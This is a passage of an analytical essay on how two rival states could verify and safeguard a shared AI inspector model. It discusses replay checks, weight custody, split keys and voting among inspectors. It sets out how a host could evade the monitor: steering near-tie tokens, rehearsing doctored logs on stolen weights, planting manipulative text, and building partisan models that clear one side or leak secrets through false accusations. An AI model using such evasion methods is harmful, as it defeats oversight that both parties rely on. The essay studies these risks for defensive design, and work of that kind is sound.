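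Karvonen and colleagues offer a method for computers that can't match exactly. The model gives each possible next token *i* a score *ℓᵢ*. The program adds random noise *gᵢ*, which it generates from a shared seed, and chooses the token with the highest value of

*ℓᵢ* + *T* × *gᵢ*,

where *T* controls how much chance affects the choice. A checker with the same weights and seed can calculate which token it would have chosen at each point. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. When a token doesn't match, the checker measures how far its score fell below the winner's. Honest rounding causes small gaps, and a different model causes larger ones. The method reliably detected a model with weights rounded to 4 bits after only 300 tokens of output.

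This works well against a company that secretly uses a cheaper model for every customer. But A might need to change very little to get the verdict it wants. If the inspector writes 5,000 tokens of notes before its verdict, and up to 2% of them are near-ties that rounding could decide either way, A has up to 100 places to choose between plausible tokens. It could try many combinations in private until the notes led to "no violation found". Those notes would differ from the checker's no more than notes from an honest run might.

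Some methods compare the model's internal values instead. Karvonen and colleagues can detect 4-bit rounding this way from two tokens, but they point out that the comparison shows only that the model could have processed a text, not that the model wrote it. A could write the notes and the verdict itself, run them through the certified model and submit genuine internal values, so exact repetition is worth the extra effort for A and B.

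### Trusting the chip

Attested hardware adds the least overhead, perhaps 5%. A chip with a trusted execution environment attests to the certified weights and settings and signs the verdict. As Song points out, B must then rely on the manufacturer's keys, the chip's internal software and its defences against anyone who has it in a laboratory. Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust a commercial manufacturer to resist foreign governments, let alone its own. If A is the United States and the chip comes from Nvidia, B has to consider that A might secretly order Nvidia to hand over a signing key. Attestation is still useful inside each of Cankaya's three clusters, where it can catch mistakes and cruder tampering without either state having to depend on it.

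### What each method would cost

The table compares the methods for an inspection of 100,000 files of 4,096 tokens each by a 32-billion-weight model. The figures cover only computing and are based on Solberg's price and his estimate that a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as an ordinary run.

| Method | Computing cost | Whose computers see A's records | What B relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested chip | About $150 | A's | The chip's manufacturer |
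| Approximate replay | About $300 | A's and the checker's | The checker, and a tolerance that A can exploit |
| Exact replay on three clusters | $400 to $500 | A's, B's and a third party's | B's own cluster |
| Proof of every verdict | At least $6,400 | A's | Mathematics and B's own checking program |

The computing is a minor expense for a state in every case. Three clusters need a guarded room, inspected cables and a way to wipe the machines afterwards, which would probably cost far more than the electricity and chips. Cankaya warns that a leak of only a few bits could matter in that setup, because B's own programmable hardware handles A's secrets. A proof avoids that risk because B's hardware never touches the records.

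Proofs also convince more people. B could show A's proof to any government, which could check it with its own program, even years later. A result from the three clusters convinces only those who trust at least one cluster or believe that the owners would not collude.

As of December 2026, exact replay is closer to being usable, although nobody has yet built Cankaya's full system. A and B could start with exact replay and require A to keep the committed records, so that A could prove any disputed verdict once zero-knowledge systems can handle a whole inspection. A state that had corrupted the clusters could then still be caught by a later check that did not depend on them. However, A would have to guard a complete copy of its most sensitive records for years.

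## Who should hold the inspector's weights?

A state with its own copy of the weights can repeat the training, run whatever tests it likes and check a disputed verdict. It can also test many doctored logs in private until it finds one that fools the inspector, then submit that one at an inspection. If neither state has a copy, neither can do this, but each has to trust a model it cannot examine.

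| Arrangement | Who can test the model fully | Who can rehearse evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Anyone | Anyone |
| A copy for each rival | A and B | A and B |
| A neutral custodian | The custodian and anyone it admits | The custodian, and any state that infiltrates it |
| Encrypted weights with a split key | Nobody, unless enough key holders agree | Any group of holders that can rebuild the key |

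If A and B already have copies, publishing the weights gives neither of them a new way to cheat. It also lets outsiders test the model and other governments rerun it. But anyone who wants to wreck the agreement can then look for phrases that make the model falsely report a violation. And if the model has memorised secret training examples, anyone can try to extract them from the weights.

### Does secrecy protect an inspector?

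Banks face a similar choice when they decide whether to publish their lending formulas. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the price of opacity as

err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*),

where *f* is the bank's formula and *f̂* is what applicants believe it to be. The first term is the share of applicants the bank misjudges when they adapt to their guess, and the second is the share it misjudges when they adapt to the real formula. If the difference is positive, the bank would do better to publish.

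Suppose applicants deserve a loan if their true score is at least 50, and anyone can add up to 10 points with tricks such as holding several credit cards. The bank allows for this by setting its cutoff at 60. If it publishes the cutoff, everyone with a true score between 50 and 60 raises their score to 60 and gets a loan. If it keeps the cutoff secret and applicants guess 58, those with true scores below 58 raise their scores only to 58, and those between 58 and 60 do nothing. Because the guess was two points too low, the bank refuses everyone between 50 and 60, though they all deserve loans.

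An honest host could suffer in the same way. If A knows how the inspector reads logs, its engineers can write them so that the inspector does not mistake lawful work for a violation. This is a good reason to publish the rule and the question, but a weaker reason to publish the weights. The bank can safely publish its formula only if the cutoff already allows for all the gaming that applicants can manage, and nobody knows how to build such a margin into a language model.

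Secret formulas also leak. Ghalme and colleagues mention a campaign in which members of the public pooled their data to reconstruct the formula of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. An inspector leaks much less, because A learns at most 1.6 bits from each inspection, so theft of the weights is a greater danger than reconstruction.

Say the inspector catches 80% of violations if A has no copy and 5% if A has rehearsed on one, and B thinks there is a 10% chance that A has stolen the file. The average chance of detection is

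0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 5% = 72.5%,

which is far above the 20% needed to deter A in the earlier example. But A knows whether it has the file. It will comply if it does not and cheat if it does, so B really faces a 10% chance that nothing deters A, and B will keep believing the clean verdicts. If both states openly hold copies, B at least knows that A can rehearse and can insist on precautions, such as a random change to the model before each inspection.

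The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body that inspects nuclear facilities, plans for an opponent who knows everything about a monitoring system except the passwords and secret keys, and who can probably get a copy of the equipment to practise on (Tolk and Zendel, 2009, *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*). By that standard, A and B can keep the weights secret as extra protection but should not rely mainly on that secrecy. A compromised key is also much easier to replace than a compromised model, which A and B would have to retrain and certify again.

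### Testing one version and sealing another

A and B could try to get the benefits of both approaches by training several versions of the inspector with the same code and data but different random seeds. They would test some openly and seal one for use in inspections. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies a related compromise, in which an institution reveals a set of possible rules but not which one it uses.

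With ten versions, the states could draw one at random to seal and test the other nine. The sealed version can be the only bad one only if exactly one of the ten is bad and the draw happens to pick it. Therefore

P(nine pass and the sealed one would fail) = P(exactly one of ten would fail) × 1/10 ≤ 1/10.

This holds however good or bad the training recipe is, as long as the states would apply the same tests to every version. It gives some protection against a bad seed or tampering with a single run, but none against poisoned documents in the shared data, which could affect all ten versions.

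The more alike the versions are, the better tests of nine predict the tenth's performance, but the more likely a file that fools the nine is to fool the tenth. The arrangement is useful only if the versions perform alike on ordinary files but are fooled by different doctored ones. That is possible because average accuracy depends on thousands of files, while an evasion may need only one. But attacks that work on one model often work on others, and A would choose a file that fooled all nine. Before relying on the sealed version, the states could measure this risk by having attackers work on eight of the nine open versions and then testing their best files on the ninth.

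Sealing a version also makes its origin harder to check. Anyone with the code, data and seed can obtain the weights by repeating the training, so A and B would have to keep the seed secret. Perhaps each could enter a hidden number into the training computer, which would combine the two and erase its copies. If the states had also published commitments to their numbers, they could reveal the numbers once the inspector was retired, rerun the training and compare the result with the hash recorded at the start. This would expose a tampered run, though possibly years too late.

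The original training would have to happen where neither state could copy the result. Harack and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre for private computations, and think serious effort could make it possible to verify data-centre AI within a few years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a mutually trusted data centre would take one to six years, and warns that rivals would probably struggle to trust existing chips. As a short-term alternative, it suggests limiting how much information can leave the building and using resident staff who have little contact with the outside world.

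### Splitting a key among five holders

A and B could encrypt the weights and divide the key so that no single custodian holds a readable file. *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation* (2022) describes threshold secret sharing, which splits a secret, here the key, into *n* shares, any *t* of which can rebuild it. The usual method, devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, encodes the secret as a point on a curve.

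To split the number 7 so that any three of five holders can recover it, a computer picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3, and calculates

*f*(*x*) = 7 + *x* + 3*x*²,

keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The five shares are *f*(1) to *f*(5), which are 11, 4, 3, 8 and 2. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so the first three holders can work out

*f*(0) = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 33 − 12 + 3 = 24,

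which leaves a remainder of 7. Two holders learn nothing, because exactly one such curve passes through their two points for every possible value of the secret. A real system does the same with a 256-bit key.

Suppose the holders are A, B, A's ally C, B's ally D, and an international body, E.

| Group | Can it rebuild the key? | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | No | No |
| A and C | No | No |
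| A and B | No | No |
| A, C and E | Yes, without B | Yes |
| B, D and E | Yes, without A | Yes |
| C, D and E | Yes, without either rival | Yes |

Any three holders can release the weights, and any three can block a release, because the other two do not have enough shares. Any three can also meet in private, rebuild the key and copy the weights without the other two noticing. They would need the encrypted file as well, but anyone who guarded that file separately could withhold it.

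If C always sides with A and D with B, E effectively decides everything, and the five-way split offers little more protection than a single custodian. It would be better to give the last three shares to independent holders. If A had an independent 20% chance of corrupting each of them, its chance of getting the two extra shares it needs would be 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%. That is about half the risk of relying on one such custodian.

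A higher threshold makes secret copying harder but blocking easier. Any *t* holders can release or copy the weights, and any *n* − *t* + 1 can block a release. If all five shares are necessary, A can stop any inspection by itself, and so can the accidental loss of one share. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to annul its election because its system needed keys from all three trustees and one had lost his, as Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports. According to NDTV, future elections will need only two. If each of five holders had a 5% chance of losing its share, a system that needed all five would fail 23% of the time, and a three-of-five system about 0.1%.

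### Running the model without rebuilding it

A split key protects the weights only in storage. Once the holders rebuild the key for an inspection, the whole model is on one computer, where somebody might copy it.

*SSNet* (2024) describes a way to run a neural network while its weights remain split. Each party holds one share of the weights and one share of the input. If *k* shares are enough to recover a secret, the method needs at least 2*k* − 1 parties, because the product of two split values takes more shares to recover than either value alone. In a three-of-five scheme, all five holders would have to join every inspection, so any one of them could block it. Any three could still secretly rebuild the weights and read A's records, which would be split in the same way. The guarantees assume that the parties follow the protocol, although *SSNet* suggests that extra protocols could deal with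 those that do not.

In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues considered such encrypted methods too slow for training large networks. They reported that each multiplication took more than 24 times as much computing with secure multi-party computation, and more than 1,000 times as much with homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted numbers. They instead proposed giving each party different layers of the model, so that neither could run it without the other.

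The protection then depends on how much compute one party would need to retrain the missing layers, compared with training the original model. Martic and colleagues tested this on image and game-playing models. The number of missing weights mattered little, and residual networks, in which each layer adds to the output of the one before, were easier to complete. They also warned that much faster retraining methods probably exist. Modern language models are residual networks, and A and B would both know the training data, so this kind of split is unlikely to stop either from rebuilding the inspector.

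### Crypto AG

A custodian or key holder has to be independent of both states, and being based in a neutral country does not guarantee that. Many governments trusted Crypto AG, a maker of cipher machines, because it was based in neutral Switzerland. But from 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company and rigged its machines so that they could read the messages. More than 120 countries bought the machines, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*. A Washington Post investigation, carried by the Daily Herald, found that at times they accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that American codebreakers decoded.

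Checking the company's owners would not have been easy, because Liechtenstein law protected the shareholders' identities. The American influence also began before the purchase. The National Security Archive (2020) traces that influence to a "gentlemen's understanding" that reportedly grew out of a 1951 meeting between the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, and a US intelligence representative.

The Swiss government did not provide a safeguard either. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020) translates the findings of a parliamentary committee. In 1993, Swiss foreign intelligence learned who owned the company, and it later used the weaknesses itself, with American consent. It did not tell the responsible ministers. The federal police investigated in 1994 and 1995, but had to stop without establishing who the owners were. A home government may therefore fail to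 notice that a foreign power controls the custodian, or may notice and decide to share the benefits.

The committee believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect the devices and influence their design. Another Swiss company did sell insecure equipment to federal agencies, but the defence department eventually found out and closed the security gap. For A and B, the right to inspect a custodian matters more than the custodian's nationality. Crypto AG could quietly weaken its machines. A published hash would stop the custodian from quietly swapping the weights, but it would not stop the custodian from giving one state a copy.

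### UN inspections in Iraq

An international institution avoids the problem of hidden owners, but it may still depend on its members. In 1991 the United Nations set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. In 1996 its chairman, Rolf Ekeus, let inspectors carry radio scanners, because the Iraqi units hiding weapons also protected Saddam Hussein. Britain, Israel and the United States decoded what the scanners recorded.

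In March 1998 the United States replaced the scanners with its own automatic equipment, according to a Washington Post article that Klevnas reproduced in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. American officials said they passed on everything relevant to the inspections and kept the rest, but UNSCOM had no way of knowing whether that was true.

The Post later reported that American technicians had carried out a second operation without UN approval. While installing equipment to transmit pictures from UNSCOM's cameras, they had reportedly hidden antennas in it to intercept Iraqi military communications. Springer, in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, notes that the US government confirmed the first operation but would not comment directly on the second, and that UNSCOM's leaders denied knowing about the second. Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition.

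A UN panel then recommended employing more staff directly, relying less on experts whom governments lend for free, buying equipment independently, and accepting intelligence from states without giving any in return (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). The UN Security Council's *UN Resolution 1284*, which created a successor to UNSCOM, required the new body's staff to be international civil servants from the broadest possible range of countries.

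An AI custodian would struggle to follow this advice. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the salaries of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on leading AI models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A custodian that could not afford such engineers would be tempted to borrow them from A or B. It would need fewer of them if it only had to guard a file.

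### The IAEA's seals and shared equipment

The IAEA is a more encouraging example. It sometimes shares measuring instruments with the operators of the nuclear plants it inspects, because duplicating them would be expensive or impractical. Tolk and Zendel explain that the shared equipment stays under the agency's seals or common seals, and that operators may not open it unless the agency is present. The agency must approve and install every software update. Operators often ask why the agency does not trust them. Tolk and Zendel answer that it has to view a partner as a potential adversary, because the independence of its findings would otherwise be in doubt.

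This arrangement relies on the agency's checks rather than on the operator's good character. IAEA figures from about 2020 list 24,800 seals in place at nuclear facilities. To protect the inspector's weights, A and B could each seal the custodian's computer, so that neither the custodian nor either rival could open it without leaving a trace.

Weights are harder to guard than nuclear material in one respect. A later count can show that uranium is missing, but copying the weights leaves the original file in place. A broken seal would show that a thief had opened the computer, but not that an authorised operator had copied the weights during a routine inspection. The custodian therefore has to make copying difficult from the start, by keeping the computer off every network and never letting one person work on it alone.

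Hardware might do part of the job. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding devices to AI chips to act as the trusted third party. Their enclosures would have to withstand tampering by a determined state, and A and B would still have to trust whoever made the devices.

### What rival states have usually chosen

Past agreements suggest that A and B may not want a custodian. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, classifies 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015, using an Uppsala University database.

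| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements (61 mechanisms) | Multilateral agreements (38 mechanisms) |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 95% | 53% |
| An institution | 5% | 47%: 26% a body the treaty created, 21% an existing one |

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who count 33 treaties in the same data, think the number of states involved explains much of this. Two states need only two sets of inspections, one in each direction, whereas 30 states inspecting one another would need 870. Their example of the bilateral approach is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Under it, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, while Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah.

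Institutions had a larger role where accusations were likely, and a neutral body's finding is harder to dismiss as politics. Chennery and colleagues found that 9 of the 21 mechanisms run by institutions were for challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects a violation, compared with 4 of the 78 run by the parties themselves.

This pattern favours giving each of two rivals its own copy of the weights. Cankaya's design, in which each state trusts only its own computers, also fits. If 30 states joined, 30 copies would be much harder to keep secret, so it would make more sense for an institution to hold the weights. Chennery and colleagues similarly recommend starting with bilateral oversight while preparing for an international inspectorate.

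The data cannot show which approach works better, because it records what states agreed to, not how many violations they caught. The 61 bilateral mechanisms also do not represent 61 separate decisions, since one treaty can contain several. The bilateral treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues name were all between Washington and Moscow, so the pattern may partly reflect the habits of two governments. Most importantly, the data is about who inspects, whereas A and B have to decide who holds the instrument.

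### What a custodian should be allowed to do

If A and B do use a custodian, perhaps to hold a sealed version alongside their own open copies, they should give the custodian as little power as possible.

| The custodian should be able to | The custodian should not be able to |
|---|---|
| Store the encrypted file and its backups under both states' seals | Decrypt the file alone |
| Check the file's hash while both states watch | Change the weights, question or settings, even to repair a fault |
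| Load the file onto the agreed computer under fixed conditions | Choose whom to inspect, or delay an inspection that meets the conditions |
| Report every access, loss or failed check to both states at once | Read the host's records or interpret the verdict |
| Destroy every copy when the agreement requires it | Take staff, equipment or money from one state without the other's consent |

The ban on repairs differs from the IAEA's practice because the IAEA draws its own conclusions from the equipment it updates. A and B's custodian would only be guarding a model that two other parties had certified, and any repair would make it a different model. The IAEA's rules on shared equipment include a useful check on the custodian. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) lists an independent vulnerability assessment as part of each joint-use arrangement.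 Before the custodian received the real weights, A and B could give it a worthless file of the same size and each appoint a team to try to steal it.

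## Would it be safer for each side to bring its own inspector?

Instead of sharing an inspector, A and B could each bring a model they trust. Both models would read the host's records inside one sealed computer, and an agreement rule would turn their outputs into one verdict. B would not have to certify a model that A might have corrupted. B could also keep its own model's weights secret, so A would have no copy to practice fooling.

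The drawback is that A would have to let B's model, which A had never examined, read its secrets. If only B received the model's answer, B could use the inspection to ask any yes-or-no question about those secrets. The answer also wouldn't convince other governments, which would have no more reason to believe B's model than to believe B.

In a comment on *Auditor in a box*, a reader warned that a false accusation can leak a secret and suggested a remedy. Five auditing companies from five countries would each supply a model, and a gate would release only what a majority of the models supported, so at least three of the five would have to collude to leak a secret. The reader was thinking of leaks, but a majority gate also changes how often the inspectors miss violations and accuse honest hosts.

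### How the rule changes the error rates

Suppose each inspector catches 90% of violations and falsely accuses the host in 2% of lawful cases, and that their errors are independent. If both of two inspectors must accuse, they catch 0.9² = 81% of violations and accuse 0.02² = 0.04% of lawful hosts. If either may accuse, they catch 1 − 0.1² = 99% but accuse 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. If two of three must accuse, they catch

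0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

of violations, and accuse

0.02³ + 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 ≈ 0.12%

of lawful hosts. The last column of the table assumes, as in an earlier example, that 20 of every 1,000 inspections involve a real violation.

| Rule | Violations caught | Lawful hosts accused | Share of accusations that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspector | 90% | 2% | 48% |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.04% | 98% |
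| Either of two | 99% | 4% | 34% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.12% | 94% |
| Three of five | 99.1% | 0.008% | Over 99% |

A 20% chance of detection was enough to deter A in the earlier example, so the states can accept missing a few more violations in return for far fewer false accusations. That favours requiring both inspectors to report a violation over acting on a report from either one. Requiring two of three inspectors to agree leads to fewer missed violations and fewer false accusations than relying on a single inspector.

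### When the inspectors take sides

Suppose A's model always clears A. If both inspectors must accuse, A has a veto. If either may accuse, B can have A condemned whenever it likes by supplying a model that always accuses A. If two of three inspectors must accuse, A's model votes to clear, B's votes to accuse, and the neutral model decides alone. The results are again 90% and 2%, and A and B still have to choose one model that both trust.

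A general condition shows when extra inspectors help. Suppose there are *n* inspectors and *k* of them must accuse. A controls *a* of them and B controls *b*. A can block every accusation if fewer than *k* inspectors are outside its control, and B can accuse at will if it controls *k*. The rule is safe from both only if

*a* ≤ *n* − *k* and *b* ≤ *k* − 1, which together require *a* + *b* ≤ *n* − 1.

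At least one inspector must therefore be outside both states' control, whatever value of *k* they choose.

Adding neutral inspectors is more useful. In a group of five with three neutrals, the votes of A's and B's models cancel out, and two of the three neutrals decide. That restores the 97.2% detection rate and the 0.12% false accusation rate. If A secretly corrupts one neutral, the other two must both accuse A to convict it, and the group still catches 81% of violations. A has to corrupt a second neutral before it can cheat safely. If B corrupts one instead, either of the remaining neutrals can condemn A, and the false accusation rate rises to about 4%.

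A careful state planning a violation would send a model that judged most records fairly and cleared only that kind of violation, rather than one that always cleared the state. The model's voting record would then look much like an honest model's.

### Tribunals with partisan members

States have long accepted tribunals on which some members lean towards the party that appointed them. Often, each party appoints one arbitrator and those two choose the chair. The arbitrator Albert Jan van den Berg examined about 150 investment disputes and found that party-appointed arbitrators had dissented in 34. In virtually all of those, the dissenter favoured the party that had appointed them.

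The *Alabama* arbitration of 1872 resembled the proposal for five models from five countries. The United States accused Britain of letting the Confederacy obtain warships from British shipyards during the American Civil War. The two countries appointed one arbitrator each, and Italy, Switzerland and Brazil appointed the other three. All five held Britain responsible for the *Alabama*, but they split three to two on another ship, the *Shenandoah*. The American and British arbitrators voted for their own countries, so the neutrals' two-to-one vote decided the matter. Britain paid the $15.5 million award, although its arbitrator refused to sign.

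The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two governments set up in 1981, shows that this can work between hostile states, though not always smoothly. Each government appoints three members, and three more come from other countries. In 1984 two Iranian members physically attacked a Swedish colleague whom they considered biased. Iran later replaced them, and the tribunal went on to settle thousands of claims.

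The tribunal normally needs a majority, so a chair who cannot persuade either side's appointee may have to move towards one appointee's position. In a 1983 case the American member, Howard Holtzmann, thought the award was too small but joined it because there would otherwise have been no majority. A and B could face a similar deadlock if A's model returned "no violation found", B's returned "violation" and the neutral model returned "cannot tell". They can avoid it by ranking "cannot tell" between the other two verdicts and releasing the median. An odd number of verdicts always has a single middle one, so no inspector has to compromise.

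Even if partisan arbitrators cancel each other out, each can make sure that the chair understands its side's case. Partisan models could do something similar for a neutral inspector. In an archive of 100,000 files, B's model could give the neutral model the numbers of the ten most suspicious files, and A's could give it the numbers of ten that explain them. The neutral model would read all twenty before deciding. The partisan models should pass on only file numbers, because a written argument could contain text designed to manipulate the neutral model. This arrangement would make the neutral model less likely to overlook evidence, but it would not correct any bias the model has.

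### Do separately built inspectors make separate mistakes?

The error rates above assume independence, and engineers once made the same assumption about software. In multi-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the programs vote on each answer. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

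The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed about 1% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent. One pair of programs, one from each university, failed together on 325 cases, when about two would be expected. In another pair, the California program failed on all 323 cases where the Virginia program failed.

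Many of the shared faults came from the same misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when the computer rounds numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. About half of the faults involved at least two programs.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. The second possibility is a concern for A and B because the inspectors that pass their acceptance tests may be more alike in their remaining errors than they were before testing.

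The programs were short. Each had to produce 241 results per case, and one wrong result counted as a failure, so two programs that failed on the same case did not necessarily make the same launch decision. The experiment covered only one application, and its researchers did not conclude that voting never works. Supporters of the method criticized the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately.

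Interest in the method has recently revived because AI makes extra versions of a program easy to write, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). A and B could use several versions of the code that adds up chip-hours, though versions written by one AI model might share the same errors.

### Language models often err together

Evidence from language models is more relevant to the inspectors themselves, and it suggests that two inspectors may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, from 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. In another, from 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company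 or with the same basic design agreed more often, but so did accurate models in general. If A and B pick the most capable candidates, they may therefore also be picking the most similar ones.

Different company names do not guarantee different models either. In the same study, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues found no public statement of a direct relationship between the two.

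When a verdict is either right or wrong, two inspectors that err on the same case always agree, so A and B need to know how often both would err on the same case. These figures don't show that, but a third experiment in the study comes closer. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Some of this correlation may reflect oddities in the human ratings, which would make all the models appear wrong in the same direction.

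Forecasting gives a similar result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 predictions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. The human figures come from different questions, so the comparison is rough. Although the three models come from competing companies, asking all three was only slightly more informative than asking one.

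A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but with 15 models some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, and the vote provided no way to identify which model was right.

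Adding weak inspectors to a strong one can make a majority vote less accurate than the strong inspector alone, even when their errors are independent. If one inspector catches 99% of violations and two others catch 80% each, a two-of-three vote catches only 95.7%. A and B should therefore not add a poor model merely because it comes from a convenient country.

### What shared errors do to the rules

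If two inspectors each err with probability *m*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

P(both err) = *m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

With *m* = 2% and *ρ* = 0, both falsely accuse a lawful host in 0.04% of cases. With *ρ* = 0.5, they do so in

0.0004 + 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.02%

of cases, about 25 times as often. The second inspector has then only halved the rate of false accusations. For missed violations, with *m* = 10%, the same correlation raises the chance that both miss from 1% to 5.5%, so the "either may accuse" rule catches 94.5% instead of 99%. Correlation does the most damage where the states were counting on a very low error rate.

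A and B can measure the correlation by giving all the inspectors the same test cases. By the earlier rule of thumb, about 7,500 lawful cases without a joint false accusation would rule out a joint rate above 0.04%. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. The inspectors in this example err often enough for such tests to work, but the objection would apply if A and B needed a joint error rate of one in many millions.

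The states need to know the right answers to these test cases. Supporters of multi-version programming sometimes proposed doing without them by running huge numbers of cases and assuming that the programs were right whenever they agreed. With language models, this would hide the shared errors that A and B are looking for. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it makes the same mistake.

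The states could deliberately make their inspectors diverse. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers identify how redundant parts could fail together and change the designs to prevent it. A and B could have one inspector read only code and chip logs and another read only engineers' messages. If the second inspector misread a joke in a message, the first would not be affected, and A would have to falsify both kinds of record consistently to fool both. But each inspector would see less evidence and would probably answer "cannot tell" more often.

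### Should the inspectors vote or draw lots?

A cheating host will look for a file that fools several inspectors at once. A and B could draw one inspector at random for each inspection, as described earlier, instead of letting them all vote. *Auditor in a box* also proposes this, on the grounds that an input that confuses one model usually does not confuse another.

Whether drawing lots or voting protects better depends on how many inspectors A can fool. The table shows each method's chance of catching a violation with five inspectors, if A's file always fools some of them and each of the others independently catches 90% of violations.

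| Inspectors A can fool | All five vote, three must accuse | One drawn at random | Three drawn at random, two must accuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 90% | 97% |
| 1 | 95% | 72% | 87% |
| 2 | 73% | 54% | 58% |
| 3 | 0% | 36% | 24% |
| 4 | 0% | 18% | 0% |

Voting is best if A can fool only one or two inspectors. But once A can fool three, voting lets A cheat without risk, and A can confirm this beforehand on its own copies of the inspectors. Drawing one inspector still leaves a 36% chance of detection, above the 20% needed to deter A, but a single inspector accuses 2% of lawful hosts. Drawing three and letting them vote is a reasonable compromise because it keeps the chance of detection at 24% and accuses only 0.12% of lawful hosts if errors are independent.

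B's secret model could also have a narrower role. *Auditor in a box* suggests that each side use its own secret filter to check for text planted to manipulate the inspector before the inspector reads it. A cannot test such text against a filter it has never seen. The filter would have read-only access and could return very little information. B could still raise false alarms or use an alarm to pass on a secret, so an alarm should lead only to a second reading by other inspectors, and the states should limit how many alarms B may raise.

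A also cannot test in advance against inspectors that are built later. In Cankaya's design, new software can re-examine old records, so a cheater has to anticipate what future software will detect. If A keeps its committed records for five years, a file that gets past every inspector in 2026 may be caught by one built in 2031. That would be too late to stop a training run, but the risk of being caught later could still deter A.

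### What disagreement gives away

More inspectors produce more outputs to protect. Three inspectors with three possible verdicts each can produce 27 combinations, which carry up to 4.8 bits. Five can produce 243, which carry up to 7.9 bits. The final verdict alone carries at most 1.6 bits.

If B could see its own model's vote, the model could signal to B by making a false accusation, as described earlier. If a gate releases only the result, the signal gets through only when the other votes are evenly split. Assuming the other inspectors are honest and independent, that happens in about 4% of lawful inspections with two-of-three voting and about 0.2% with three-of-five. If an accusation from either inspector is enough, B's model can always send its signal, which is another reason to avoid that rule.

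Revealed votes would help A too. Each vote would show A how B's secret model reacts to a file that A wrote, and after enough inspections A would know which disguises work on that model. So neither state should see individual votes while the inspectors are in use.

The states also need a rule for when inspectors disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two systems from the 1980s that each ran two programs in parallel. On the Airbus A310, the system controlling the wing flaps disconnected if the programs differed too much, and backup procedures let the flight continue safely. On a Swedish railway, a disagreement turned the signals red. An inspection has no equally safe default, because clearing a guilty host and accusing an innocent one can both destroy the agreement. "Cannot tell" is the nearest equivalent, but if any disagreement produced it, each side could force that result with its own model.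 Under the median rule, a single partisan inspector cannot force it unless the others are divided.

A and B would still want to know if one inspector constantly disagreed with the rest. After every 50 inspections, the sealed computer could release only a count of how often each inspector had differed from the final verdict. For five inspectors, these counts would reveal at most 28 bits, or little more than half a bit per inspection. They would expose an inspector that regularly favored one side, but not one that A had built to misbehave only once.

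### Split samples and laboratory tests

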